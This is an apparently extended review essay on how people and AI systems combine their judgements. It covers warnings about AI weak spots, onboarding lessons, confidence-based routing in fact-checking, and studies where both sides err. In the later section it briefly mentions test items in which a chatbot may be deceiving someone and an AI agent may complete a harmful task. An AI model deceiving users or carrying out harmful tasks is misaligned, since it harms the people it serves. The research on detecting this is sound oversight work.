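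People may also misread percentages. Lai and Tan falsely told some participants that their model was only 50% accurate, and these participants followed it more often than people who were told nothing about its accuracy. When the researchers added that this meant being right "5 out of 10 times", the extra reliance largely disappeared. The review warnings used bare percentages, so some participants may have taken them as a reason to trust the AI. However, Lai and Tan did not test figures below 50%. And if most people had read the warnings this way, the warned group should have done clearly worse on those reviews than people working alone, but the two groups did about equally well.

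Another possibility is that people are slow to learn to do the opposite of what a usually wrong adviser recommends. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes an experiment in which people predicted the price of a fictitious stock with help from advisers who were right more often than chance, about as often as chance, or less often. Participants kept following the advisers more than their records justified, even after meeting each one several times.

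Participants may also have lacked a reason to work it out. Cabrera and colleagues paid them a flat $2, with no bonus for right answers. They defend this by noting that their unaided participants did about as well on reviews as Lai and Tan's, who did earn a bonus. But effort hardly matters when people are close to guessing, so the comparison cannot show whether a bonus would have made people think harder about the warnings. Some participants seem to have learned as they went. In an exploratory analysis, the warned group's accuracy on reviews rose by about 0.6 points with each review (p = .020), or about 18 points over the session. The analysis did not separate reviews with warnings from those without.

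### Relying more on the AI elsewhere

Unexpectedly, the warnings also helped people with the 20 reviews that had no warning. On those reviews, the AI without warnings raised accuracy by about 13.5 points over unaided people, and the AI with warnings raised it by about 20.5. The seven-point difference is between one and two more right answers per person. Cabrera and colleagues attribute it to warnings showing people that the AI's errors fall into a few recognisable types. An AI known to fail on short reviews and exclamation marks looks safer on other reviews than one that seems to fail at random.

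Martin, the archivist, gained in the same way when he handed the clean pages to the AI. Knowing where an AI fails can therefore help even a person who has no skill there. The benefit can be larger for a weaker user, who has more to gain from following the AI where it is strong. On ordinary satellite images, which people could already label well, the warnings added only about one point to the gain from the AI.

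Someone who used the AI ideally from the start would not have needed the warnings to follow it on ordinary reviews. The researchers had introduced it as 90% accurate, and a reader who is right 56% of the time should follow the AI whether its accuracy on those reviews is 90% or 95%. If the warnings helped, it was because people had been relying on the AI too little, and they still relied on it too little afterwards. Assuming people alone were right on 56% of the ordinary reviews, those given warnings were right on about 77%, and would have been right on 95% if they had copied the AI. They each lost nearly four right answers by not copying it on these reviews, compared with about one by not reversing its answers on its weak reviews.

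The evidence for the indirect gain is suggestive but weak. Both the warned and unwarned groups did significantly better than people alone on ordinary reviews, but the paper does not report a significant difference between the two groups. The intervals are wide enough that the true difference could be zero or well over ten points. Participants who saw warnings also did not rate the AI as significantly more trustworthy or helpful, or say they were more likely to use it again.

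In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern and measured reliance directly. Their 272 participants predicted whether people in California earned more than $80,000, most with help from an AI that was right in 80% of cases. One group saw only the AI's answer. Another also saw the AI's accuracy for similar individuals, which the researchers obtained by training a second, simpler model to sort cases by how often the AI got them wrong. People who saw this figure had more than twice the odds of following the AI when it was right.

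The researchers chose cases so that the figure was low for half of the AI's errors and misleadingly high for the other half. People followed the AI's errors less often when the figure was low and more often when it was high, with no significant change overall. Most of the improvement in accuracy must therefore have come from following right answers more often. Average accuracy was 81.5% with the figure and 79.0% without it, a small difference of one case in 40 that could be chance. The comparison with the hotel reviews is also imperfect because Behzad and colleagues showed a figure for every case, and a high figure openly encouraged people to accept the AI's answer.

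### What the simulated AI leaves uncertain

Cabrera and colleagues told everyone who used the AI in their experiment that it was 90% accurate, but it was right on only 73% of the items they saw. The researchers needed enough errors to study, and an AI that was really 90% accurate would have made too few in the time available. They argue that the discrepancy should not affect comparisons between conditions, because it was the same in all of them. But the warnings partly corrected the false impression, while people without warnings had only the inflated figure. Some of the warnings' benefit in the woodpecker task may therefore have come from correcting that figure.

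The participants were also lay people doing short paid tasks. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that professionals might notice an AI's failures more often, or be less influenced by a description of them. The satellite results fit this suggestion, since people who could already see the errors gained little from a warning.

The share of difficult items also matters. A third of the items in each session were of a type on which the AI was weak. If an AI is 95% accurate on ordinary cases, 30% accurate on weak ones and 90% accurate overall, only about 8% of cases are weak. Someone who always followed that AI would gain about five points of accuracy by correcting all its errors on those cases. The seven-point gain on ordinary reviews, if it is real and carries over to the other 92% of cases, would add more than six points.

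## Teaching when to ignore an AI on traffic lights and exam questions

The warnings about hotel reviews gave only the AI's accuracy, so readers had to guess whether they could do better themselves. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) also measured people's accuracy. They used both measures to find where people should switch between relying on the AI and relying on themselves, then taught the results in short lessons. The lessons raised accuracy on blurred photographs of traffic lights, where people and the AI were about equally good, but made no detectable difference on exam questions, where the AI was 20 points more accurate.

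### Finding the cases where people should change

The method starts from three records for each case: what a person answers alone, what the AI answers, and whether a person who can see the AI's answer chooses to use it. The third record shows when people already tend to rely on the AI.

A program converts each case into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar cases get similar numbers. It then searches for regions. A region is a cluster of similar cases with a single recommendation, either to use the AI's answer or to ignore it. For each candidate region N, the program calculates a gain:

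gain = errors in N if people keep to their habits − errors in N if they follow the recommendation

In simplified form, the gain of a region N is G(N) = Σ [ℓ(yᵢ, pᵢ) − ℓ(yᵢ, qᵢ)], summed over the cases i in N. Here yᵢ is the right answer, pᵢ is the answer from following habit, qᵢ is the answer from following the recommendation, and ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The program keeps a region only if its gain exceeds a set minimum, its size falls within set limits, and most of its cases favour the same recommendation.

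G divided by the total number of cases estimates the value of error knowledge in the formula used for Ruth and Martin. If both archivists accept the AI's readings of the damaged entries, telling them to ignore the AI there has a gain of 30 for Martin but −10 for Ruth, so the program would not teach her that lesson. If she were already transcribing those entries herself, telling her to use the AI would have a gain of 10. Entries that both Ruth and the AI misread add nothing to the sum. A list of the AI's weak spots would include the damaged pages in all these situations.

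Mozannar and colleagues wanted rules that people could learn, so they needed descriptions of the regions. Some medical systems do without descriptions because a program chooses between the person and the AI. In an earlier experiment, they had asked participants to describe the regions themselves, and only half did so accurately. This time a language model wrote the descriptions. They gave it 15 cases from inside a region and five from outside, and it summarised the difference. A program then searched for the outside case that best fitted the summary and the inside case that fitted it worst, and the model revised its summary to account for them. For a region of empty highways at night, the first summary did not say that there were no cars. After the program found a night-time street full of cars, the model added that the highways were uncongested.

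Each region became one lesson. Participants answered a sample case with the AI's output on screen, then learned whether they and the AI were right. Next they saw the region's description, the recommendation, how accurate people and the AI each were in that region, and a gallery of further examples. Participants repeated a lesson if they got its sample case wrong.

### Blurred traffic lights

In the first task, participants judged whether a blurred photograph taken from a car contained a traffic light. An object-detection model drew a box around any light it found and gave a confidence score. Twenty-five people supplied the initial data on 400 images, and the researchers trained more models to extend those answers and habits to the rest of the collection. The program found ten regions. The researchers then recruited four groups of 50 new people. Some groups worked under two conditions, with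 20 images in each condition.

| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI and case-by-case advice | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI, after lessons and with advice | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 points compared with using the AI without them, a significant gain after correction for multiple comparisons (p = .042). People who had the lessons also decided faster, in about six seconds per image instead of nearly eight. They pressed the button to use the AI's answer on 25.5% of images, compared with 16.5% for people without lessons. Every participant had seen a card giving the AI's accuracy on several kinds of image, so the lessons helped more than a list of strengths and weaknesses alone.

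The gain was still small compared with what was possible. After the lessons, people scored 3.6 points higher than the AI alone. The oracle ceiling is the accuracy from always picking the right answer when either the person or the AI has it. If people's errors were unrelated to the AI's, that ceiling would have been about 95%, roughly 16 points above the AI alone.

It is unclear which part of the lessons helped. Many of the descriptions were vague. One, "various scenes of city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", could fit most photographs taken from a car. When the researchers planted known regions in simulated road-image data, the regions their program found matched the planted ones barely better than chance (0.02 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match).

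Practice with feedback may explain some of the lessons' benefit. One group took a shorter course of only practice and feedback, with examples from regions that an older method had chosen by the AI's errors. They scored 80.4%, which was not significantly better than the group with no lessons. But they were only 2.2 points below the group with the full lessons, a difference with a standard error of about 1.9 points. The experiment therefore leaves open whether choosing regions by comparing people with the AI works better than choosing them by the AI's errors alone. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed 74 earlier papers and found tentative evidence that human–AI combinations did better when participants got feedback on how their decisions had turned out.

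### Exam questions

The second task used four-option questions from 14 subjects, including marketing, anatomy and logical fallacies. The AI was GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, which gave an answer and a one-sentence explanation. The researchers chose five subjects in which it did much better than its average, five in which it did much worse and four in between. Participants answered 15 questions per condition, and the lessons covered seven regions.

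People scored 74.4% after the lessons and 75.0% without them. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about five points worse to four points better, so a modest benefit is still possible. The lessons also barely changed how often people relied on the AI, which was on about 40% of questions.

Another group had no lessons but saw the recommendation and the region's description beside the AI's answer whenever a question fell in one of the regions. They scored 69.8%, about five points below people who had the AI without this advice, and took six seconds longer per question. On its own, the difference in scores would have a p-value of about .04 (t = −2.08), but the researchers made five comparisons with the same group, and after correction the p-value was .101. The advice may have done harm, but the evidence is weak. On traffic lights, people with the same kind of advice scored four points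 higher than people without it, but that difference was not significant either.

Mozannar and colleagues give the gap in ability as one reason why the lessons did not help on exam questions. When an AI is 20 points ahead, people will outperform it in fewer subjects, so advice to ignore it will seldom be good. A mathematical model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) similarly implies that freely accepting a more accurate AI's advice can work well even for someone who is bad at spotting its mistakes.

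Despite the gap, people may still have had something to contribute. If their errors were unrelated to the AI's, the oracle ceiling would have been about 87%. The true ceiling is probably lower, since a hard question is often hard for both. Still, someone who could pick out the individual questions the AI got wrong might have scored well above 75%. A lesson about a whole subject can help with this only if the person outperforms the AI across much of that subject.

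The other reason is that the AI's explanations often expressed doubt. For example, one included the remark that the question "does not specify which president". Such a remark is more precise than a lesson about US politics because it applies to a particular question. If people were already using these remarks, the lessons had less to add. That would also help explain why people with the AI scored two points above the AI alone, although the difference could be due to chance. This account is plausible but untested, because no group saw the AI's answers without its explanations.

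Another possibility is that people never learned where the AI was weak. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, reusing Mozannar and colleagues' questions and descriptions. Before and after the lessons, they asked 20 people, drawn from doctoral students in language processing and their friends, whether they would use the AI on each question. Eighteen became better at predicting when it would fail (p = .0009). On questions about global facts, which include figures such as military spending, their success rate rose from 13% to 87%. Few people know such figures, so most of those who learned to distrust the AI there would probably still have had to guess. Stringham and colleagues list as an open problem how to help users who know they should not use an AI but cannot do the task themselves.

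The study had no control group that answered the questions twice without lessons, and its participants were very different from the online workers in the original experiment. The lessons also varied in quality. On questions about moral scenarios, success at predicting the AI's failures fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because people applied descriptions to questions that they did not fit. Stringham and colleagues also tested whether the region-finding program could identify subjects in which the AI was known to be weak. It scored between 2.4 and 3.1 out of 5 on exam questions in mathematics and health. A language model that was given all the questions the AI had got wrong, and asked what they had in common, scored 4.5 in mathematics and 3.5 in health. The program was set to look only for AI errors, so the test does not measure how well it finds regions where people have an advantage. Still,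 poor lessons remain a serious alternative to the explanation that people were too weak to benefit.

### When people or the AI are stronger overall

A much larger body of evidence also suggests that relative ability matters. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments to compare people using an AI with either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations. It did better by 0.46 when people alone outperformed the AI, and worse by 0.54 when the AI alone outperformed people.

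They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves. In the experiment they cite, by Cabrera and colleagues, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone on birds, where people were stronger than the AI, but worse than the AI alone on hotel reviews, where people were weaker.

The same pattern could arise without any difference in judgement. Suppose one party is right on 80% of cases and the other on 70%, with unrelated errors. Suppose also that when the AI disagrees with them, people accept 36% of its correct advice and 12% of its wrong advice, the rates Grgić-Hlača and colleagues estimated for one of their advisers. If people are more accurate than the AI, the combination scores about 82%, two points above people alone. If the AI is more accurate, the combination scores about 77%, three points below the AI alone.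 People are equally discerning in both situations, but in the second they keep too many of their own answers. There they most need to learn to rely on the AI more, and a lesson about where it errs could lower the combined score further.

The average may also have changed over time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect among its 2022–23 studies. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled newer experiments with generative AI and again found that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, this time by 0.35 standard deviations. Working with the AI improved people's performance more when the AI was stronger than they were than when it was weaker, but beating their own unaided performance is an easier test than beating the AI.

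People working with an AI can outperform it even when it is much more accurate than they are, particularly when they can talk to it. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed the answers of 667 people to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone were right 55.5% of the time and GPT-4o 71%, yet people who conversed with GPT-4o outperformed it. People with an AI improved on their own scores even on questions that the AI could not solve alone. However, when Riedl and Weidmann re-analysed the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, in which people saw the AI's advice but could not reply, they found that people with the AI did worse than people alone on every item that the AI got wrong. People who can talk to an AI can ask it to check a step or try another approach, which they cannot do with a one-sentence explanation. Some of the benefit may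 simply come from giving the AI more attempts.

### Carrying rules over to new tasks

Teaching people when to ignore an AI would take less work if their advantages on one set of tasks held on others. Shi and colleagues tested this by turning patterns that Xu and colleagues had observed earlier into instructions for a language model, which sent each new question either to people or to an AI. The model was supposed to give people questions that a web search could answer, careful mechanical work such as counting characters, and conversations that might involve manipulation.

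Across eight sets of questions, this routing was about one point less accurate than the AI alone and 15 points below the oracle ceiling. On questions about different cultures, it was seven points less accurate than the AI and within a point of people's accuracy, which suggests that the model sent most of those questions to people, who were less accurate than the AI. On spotting lies by language models, it was about five points more accurate than the AI but seven points less accurate than people, so it probably sent people too few of those questions. Shi and colleagues conclude that people's advantages may be specific to particular kinds of task. Mozannar and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring people on the task itself, but they then need new data whenever the task, the people or the AI changes.

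## Checking facts where people outperform an unsure AI

In the income experiment by Zhang and colleagues, workers were no more accurate than the AI even where it was unsure, so they gained nothing by deciding those cases alone. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes a task in which people outperformed an unsure AI. An AI and a group of online workers checked whether sentences written by a chatbot were true. Using people's answers only where the AI was unsure raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. The researchers then looked for ways to help people judge those sentences better, and accuracy reached 91.3%.

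### The checker and its confidence score

The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three raters trained in fact-checking judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as the truth.

The AI checker was a version of the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on fact-checks written by people. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. A sentence counted as accurate only if every claim in it was accurate.

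To get a confidence score, Jain and colleagues ran the checker 50 times on each sentence and discarded runs that broke the formatting rules, which left an average of about 33 per sentence. They took the most common verdict as the AI's answer and the share of runs that gave it as the AI's confidence. If 20 out of 33 runs called a sentence accurate, for example, the AI's answer was "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61. The score could not fall below 0.5 because there were only two possible verdicts. It is low when the runs disagree, perhaps because they found conflicting pages. If nearly all the runs make the same mistake, the score is high even though the answer is wrong.

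The human raters were 475 workers from Prolific, an online recruitment platform. They had passed a filter for general competence but were not trained fact-checkers. They could research each sentence online and saw nothing from the AI. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time. The researchers had an average of 5.5 ratings for each sentence, and the majority verdict was right 80.6% of the time. (An appendix to the paper gives 84.7%, which is also below the AI's 87.7%.)

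### Thirty more right answers

Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's answer when its confidence was above 0.62 and used the human majority's answer for the other 280 sentences. The paper reports accuracy on those 280 and on the whole set, so accuracy on the 1,638 the AI answered can be calculated.

| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI right | Human majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92% | 82% |
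| 0.62 or below | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

A lead of 10.8 percentage points on 280 sentences is about 30 more correct answers. Across all 1,918 sentences, those answers raise accuracy by 1.6 points, from 87.7% to 89.3% (p = .012).

The gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured it. But a range of thresholds below 0.74 also improved on the AI alone, and 0.62 worked again in a later round with new ratings of the same sentences.

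The rule also leaves many errors uncorrected. The AI got about 236 sentences wrong, and on about 125 of these its confidence was above 0.62, so the rule did not use people's answers. Even perfect fact-checking of the 280 sentences on which its confidence was 0.62 or lower would have raised overall accuracy only to 93.5%.

### Why people did better where the AI was unsure

Jain and colleagues attribute the gain to two conditions. First, the confidence score tracked the AI's errors, so the AI's accuracy was about 32 points lower on the sentences it was unsure about. Second, people's accuracy fell by only about 11 points on those sentences. The AI led by ten points on the other sentences, so its accuracy had to fall by over ten points more than people's before using their answers could help. These conditions may not hold in other work. When Xu and colleagues later tried routing by confidence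 on a wider range of tasks, it added only 0.4 points.

People's errors overlapped with the AI's. In the second round of the experiment, where the AI was unsure about a sentence, unaided individuals were right on 71.3% of the sentences it got right and 61.5% of those it got wrong. A typical rater judging all 280 of these sentences alone would therefore have corrected about 68 of the AI's errors and replaced about 49 of its right answers with wrong ones, for a net gain of 19 or 20. Majority voting increased this gain.

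Web search may have helped people. Workers on the income task had only eight facts about each person and could not look up more, whereas someone checking a claim about algae in lakes can keep reading until the answer is clear. But the AI could search too, so web access alone cannot explain people's lead. People may have used it better, because they could open whole pages while the AI worked from short extracts, usually a couple of sentences from each page. Jain and colleagues did not vary people's access to the web, so their experiment can't test this explanation.

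In another fact-checking experiment, only the people had web access. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 1,501 US adults to judge statements drawn from Wikipedia. Each statement came with a Google search link and the language model GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true. When the estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to copy the AI. In a second stage with 2,000 people, the researchers used people's answers when the estimate was between 33% and 69%, and the AI's answers otherwise. This combination was 74.9% accurate, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone.

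If people did better than the AI because they could search, an AI that can also search should remove most of their lead. In an August 2026 revision of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much the best division of labour would add to different AI models that state a probability in words.

| AI | AI alone | Gain from using people where they are likelier to be right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without web search | 67.5% | 3.2 points |
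| GPT-5.6 Sol without web search | 80.4% | 0.7 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4% | about 0.4 points |

Most of people's contribution disappeared with the stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, even without web access. This suggests that people had mainly been supplying facts that GPT-4o did not know and GPT-5.6 Sol did, whether or not they found those facts by searching. *Confirmation bias* re-analysed earlier experiments in which people seemed able to check stronger AI systems, and similarly found that people had probably succeeded partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

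The estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol are predictions, because nobody in the experiment worked with it. They assume that people do as well on statements Sol is unsure about as on those GPT-4o was equally unsure about. But statements that leave a stronger model unsure even with web access may well be harder for people too, and then even 0.4 points would be too high.

### Nine kinds of help

Using people's answers on the 280 sentences made their accuracy there the limiting factor. Jain and colleagues therefore tested whether the AI could help people with sentences on which it was itself less accurate than they were. They divided new ratings among ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked unaided and each of the others saw a different selection of the checker's output:

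- One group saw only the search results.
- Another saw the search results and the evidence, meaning the quotations that the AI had selected from them.
- Six groups saw various combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence, some of them with the evidence.
- A "debate" group saw two full outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not.

Only showing the search results and evidence together raised accuracy significantly, from 67.3% to 73.3% for individual raters (p = .023). The next table compares this combination with a fuller display that added the AI's reasoning and verdicts. The last figure in the bottom row is not in the paper but follows from the other two.

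| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

For someone judging all 280 sentences, the fuller display would add about 25 right answers where the AI was right and remove about 18 where it was wrong. The net gain of seven was too small to distinguish from chance. Evidence alone would add about 14 right answers where the AI was right and, if anything, a few where it was wrong.

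People also followed wrong verdicts more often when they saw the verdict with only a confidence score (p = .042). The score was 0.62 or lower for all these sentences, and the screen labeled such scores as low. These raters were correctly told that the AI was unsure and had a better fallback than its answer, yet they still did worse on its errors than people who saw nothing. The confidence score was more useful for deciding which sentences to give people than for helping them judge those sentences.

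Showing readers only the evidence may work better because an AI can find the right page but draw the wrong conclusion from it. A reader who sees only the quotation has to draw their own conclusion and may get it right. Jain and colleagues sorted sentences by whether the AI's final verdict was right, so some of the sentences it got wrong may have come with good evidence.

Other experiments also suggest that explanations can take the place of reading. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared language models with search engines as aids for 80 online workers. The workers relied too much on the models' explanations when these were wrong. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on claims, with the underlying documents one click away. Participants found the documents the most useful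 source in every condition, but used them less when the AI also explained its verdicts.

Search results without selected quotations made no detectable difference (68.7%), and neither did the debate (64.9%). Raters may have ignored both. The debate had twice as much text as the next longest display, and the researchers had not trained the AI to argue for both sides.

Lack of effort does not seem to explain why people followed wrong verdicts. In a related test, the researchers offered to double raters' hourly pay if they got at least 80% right. The offer did not significantly raise overall accuracy, with or without help, and people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still followed its mistakes.

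The p-value makes the benefit of evidence look more certain than it is. The researchers compared nine kinds of help with the same unaided group, and even if none of them worked, at least one would appear to help this convincingly about one time in ten. Evidence was also not significantly better than most of the other displays. The result is more believable because it fits earlier work by Si and colleagues, but it needs to be replicated with new sentences.

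### Reaching 91.3%

The ten groups provided too few ratings per sentence for majority votes to help. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up in which 264 people saw the search results and evidence. Individual ratings of the 280 sentences were right 75.1% of the time, and majority verdicts 84.5%. Combining these verdicts with the AI's answers on the other sentences brought overall accuracy to 91.3%, significantly above the 89.3% reached with unaided people (p = .001).

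The combined system got about 69 more sentences right than the AI alone. At the follow-up's average pace, collecting five or six ratings for each of 280 sentences would take roughly 100 hours, or about an hour and a half per extra correct answer. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious an error would be.

Evidence may not account for all of the last two points. The follow-up was open to everyone who had taken part before, so some of its raters were more experienced than those who produced the 89.3%.

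### Practised raters

A third round recruited from the same pool of workers, who by then had more practice at checking facts, some of it on other teams' projects. Four groups, averaging 471 people each, rated sentences from the whole set. Unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all the sentences. That was up from 75.1% in the first round but still below the AI's accuracy. On the 280 sentences, they were about as accurate as earlier raters had been with evidence.

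| Raters | Help | Individual accuracy on the 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Second round | None | 67.3% |
| Second round | Search results and evidence | 73.3% |
| Follow-up, including earlier raters | Search results and evidence | 75.1% |
| Third round | None | 74.1% |
| Third round | Full output, including verdicts and confidence | 70.0% |

Evidence no longer made a detectable difference (p = .647). The full output lowered individual accuracy by about four points (p = .004), although it had done no overall harm in the second round. With majority votes, the combined system was right on 90.3% of all sentences when people worked unaided, 90.5% when they saw evidence and 88.9% when they saw the full output.

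A simple explanation is that practised raters lost more accuracy by following the AI. The AI was still right on 60.5% of the 280 sentences. Unaided raters were more accurate than the AI by about seven points in the second round and about 14 in the third, so the expected loss each time a rater deferred to it was about twice as large in the third round. Practised raters may also have learned to find good sources themselves, which would explain why the AI's quotations stopped helping.

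Practice is the most likely reason for the improvement, but the researchers did not randomly assign people more or less practice, and weaker raters may have been less likely to return. The third round's majority votes used fewer ratings per sentence than the follow-up's, so the drop from 91.3% to 90.5% does not show that evidence had become less useful. The comparison between groups within the third round better supports that conclusion.

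### Improving the fallback or replacing it

Jain and colleagues made their raters better at the 280 sentences instead of passing those sentences to experts. Sending them to the trained fact-checkers would have raised overall accuracy to 93.5%, 5.8 points above the AI alone, because the fact-checkers' verdicts defined the right answers. Ordinary workers with evidence, majority voting and some earlier practice achieved 3.6 of those points.

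Evidence raised individual accuracy on the 280 sentences by about six points. Raters in the third round were about seven points more accurate than earlier raters even without evidence, and giving them evidence added little or nothing. Majority voting raised accuracy by more than nine points in the follow-up, even though those raters already had evidence. For a group already good at finding sources, collecting more opinions may therefore be a better use of money than building a better assistant.

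It is less clear whether an AI can also teach people to do better without it. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) had 67 people judge news items over a month, with a chatbot that argued for the right answer. Accuracy rose by 21% with the chatbot's help. But when people judged new items alone after talking to it, their accuracy was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) also reports that performance dropped sharply when people lost an AI's help after using it for only 10 to 15 minutes.

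In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, people gained more from an AI's help during the test if they had also trained with it, the opposite of what happened with the practised fact-checkers. People who had not trained with the AI scored 67.8% without its help in the test and 75.5% with it, while those who had trained with it scored 71.0% without its help and 81.3% with it.

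## Judging hard questions and AI conduct when both sides are often wrong

In the fact-checking experiment, people improved on the AI because they were more accurate than it was where it was unsure. Rishub Jain, that paper's first author, then led two larger studies that tried similar methods on a wider range of tasks. The first, by Xu and colleagues, came out in May 2026 and used hard questions about science, logic, facts and long stories, along with transcripts in which a chatbot might be deceiving someone. The second, by Shi and colleagues, came out in October and used tasks closer to AI safety, such as deciding whether a household robot should refuse a request. In each study, people and the AI were both wrong on more than a fifth of the questions. On many others only one of them was right, but no method reliably identified which one.

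### The questions and the raters

Xu and colleagues collected 1,886 questions from nine existing test sets and recruited 420 online workers. Three workers answered each question, and the majority answer counted as the group's answer. The workers had experience evaluating AI systems but were not experts in the subjects. They could search the web and consult other AI tools, as long as they did not rely entirely on those tools. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small model from OpenAI. The main results come from 952 questions that the researchers had not used to set their routing rules.

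Shi and colleagues used 3,957 questions from eight test sets and kept answers from 416 workers, again with three people per question. They compared these answers with those of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

| | Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini | Shi and colleagues, Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| People right | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| Both right | 41.0% | 49.8% |
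| Only the AI right | 27.9% | 15.5% |
| Only people right (correctable share) | 8.9% | 12.7% |
| Both wrong | 22.2% | 22.0% |
| Oracle ceiling | 77.8% | 78.0% |

The both-wrong share for Sonnet is 100% minus the oracle ceiling.

These shares describe questions that the researchers chose for their difficulty. Shi and colleagues reviewed more than forty test sets, looking for ones on which a screening model scored below 70%. They most often rejected a set because AI already did too well on it. In a funding request, *Human-AI Complementarity for Identifying Harm*, Jain had proposed using tasks on which people and AI systems both scored below 70%. Xu and colleagues also looked for questions on which AI does much better than lay people, which helps explain the 19-point gap in their study. The share of questions that both people and AI get wrong could be far smaller in ordinary work.

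### Questions that both got wrong

Hard questions alone do not account for a both-wrong share of 22%. People were wrong on 37.5% of the questions in the October study and Sonnet on 34.7%. If their errors had been unrelated, they would both have been wrong on only 13.0%. Shi and colleagues call the difference, here 9.0 points, the excess joint error, and show that it comes straight out of the correctable share:

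correctable share = P(people right) × P(AI wrong) − excess joint error

If people's errors had been unrelated to Sonnet's, people could have corrected Sonnet on 21.7% of all questions (0.625 × 0.347). Because the errors overlapped, they could correct it on only 12.7%. The same calculation for the study by Xu and colleagues gives a drop from 15.5% to 8.9%, though some of that overlap may have come from raters consulting other AI tools.

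Some of the shared errors may also be faults in the answer key. In one test set used by Shi and colleagues, raters chose the better of two chatbot replies, and the correct answer was the one the original user had preferred. But raters did not see the earlier conversation, which could have explained the preference. In another set, the researchers found a transcript whose label seemed to record whether an AI agent had completed a harmful task, rather than whether it had behaved suspiciously. A rater who judged the agent's behaviour correctly could therefore be marked wrong.

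Overlap between human and AI errors did the most harm on questions where the AI was unsure, which is where people might be expected to help. Xu and colleagues looked separately at 122 test questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence. The AI was right on 37.7% of them, individual raters on 28.4% and the majority of three raters on 35.2%. Giving all 122 questions to people and using the majority's answers would have produced three fewer right answers than using the AI's. Always choosing correctly between the majority and the AI would have produced 65 right answers, or 53.3%. Both were wrong on the other 57 questions, so the right answer had to come from another source.

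That source would not have to be very good. An expert who answered 60% of these questions correctly would do better than choosing perfectly between the people's answers and the AI's. Under the escalation rule, consulting that expert instead of accepting the AI's answer would be worthwhile if it cost less than about 0.22 of the loss from an error. Abstaining would be worthwhile if leaving a question blank did less than 0.62 times as much harm as an error. Neither study measured what experts or abstention would have achieved, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that experts could change the results, particularly on advanced science. A stronger AI model might also answer many of the questions that GPT-5-mini got wrong.

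People and the AI together sometimes found an answer that neither had found alone. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller ones, answer those it was confident about, leave the rest to a person, and then combine the results. On 11 very specialised exam questions from the low-confidence set, this method got two right, while the AI and the majority of unaided raters got none. On 20 factual questions, it got 11 right, compared with nine for unaided people and six for the AI. The factual questions often required several separate facts, which a person could look up one at a time.

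But splitting up a question can also lose its point. The method got one of 12 graduate-level science questions right, while unaided people got six. It failed on all 17 deception transcripts. In one, the AI turned a conversation about gardening into ten questions about gardening, none about whether the chatbot was behaving suspiciously. Across the 122 questions, the method was right on 29.5%, worse than unaided people.

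### Knowing which answer to use

People had the right answer to 85 of the 952 questions that GPT-5-mini got wrong in the main test. Xu and colleagues tried to identify these questions by setting thresholds on the AI's confidence, and sometimes on people's confidence too. The best rule raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a net gain of four questions. It used people's answers on only nine of the 85.

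The AI's average confidence shows why so many were missed.

| Who was right | Questions | AI's average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 390 | 81% |
| Only the AI | 266 | 77% |
| Only people | 85 | 65% |
| Neither | 211 | 52% |

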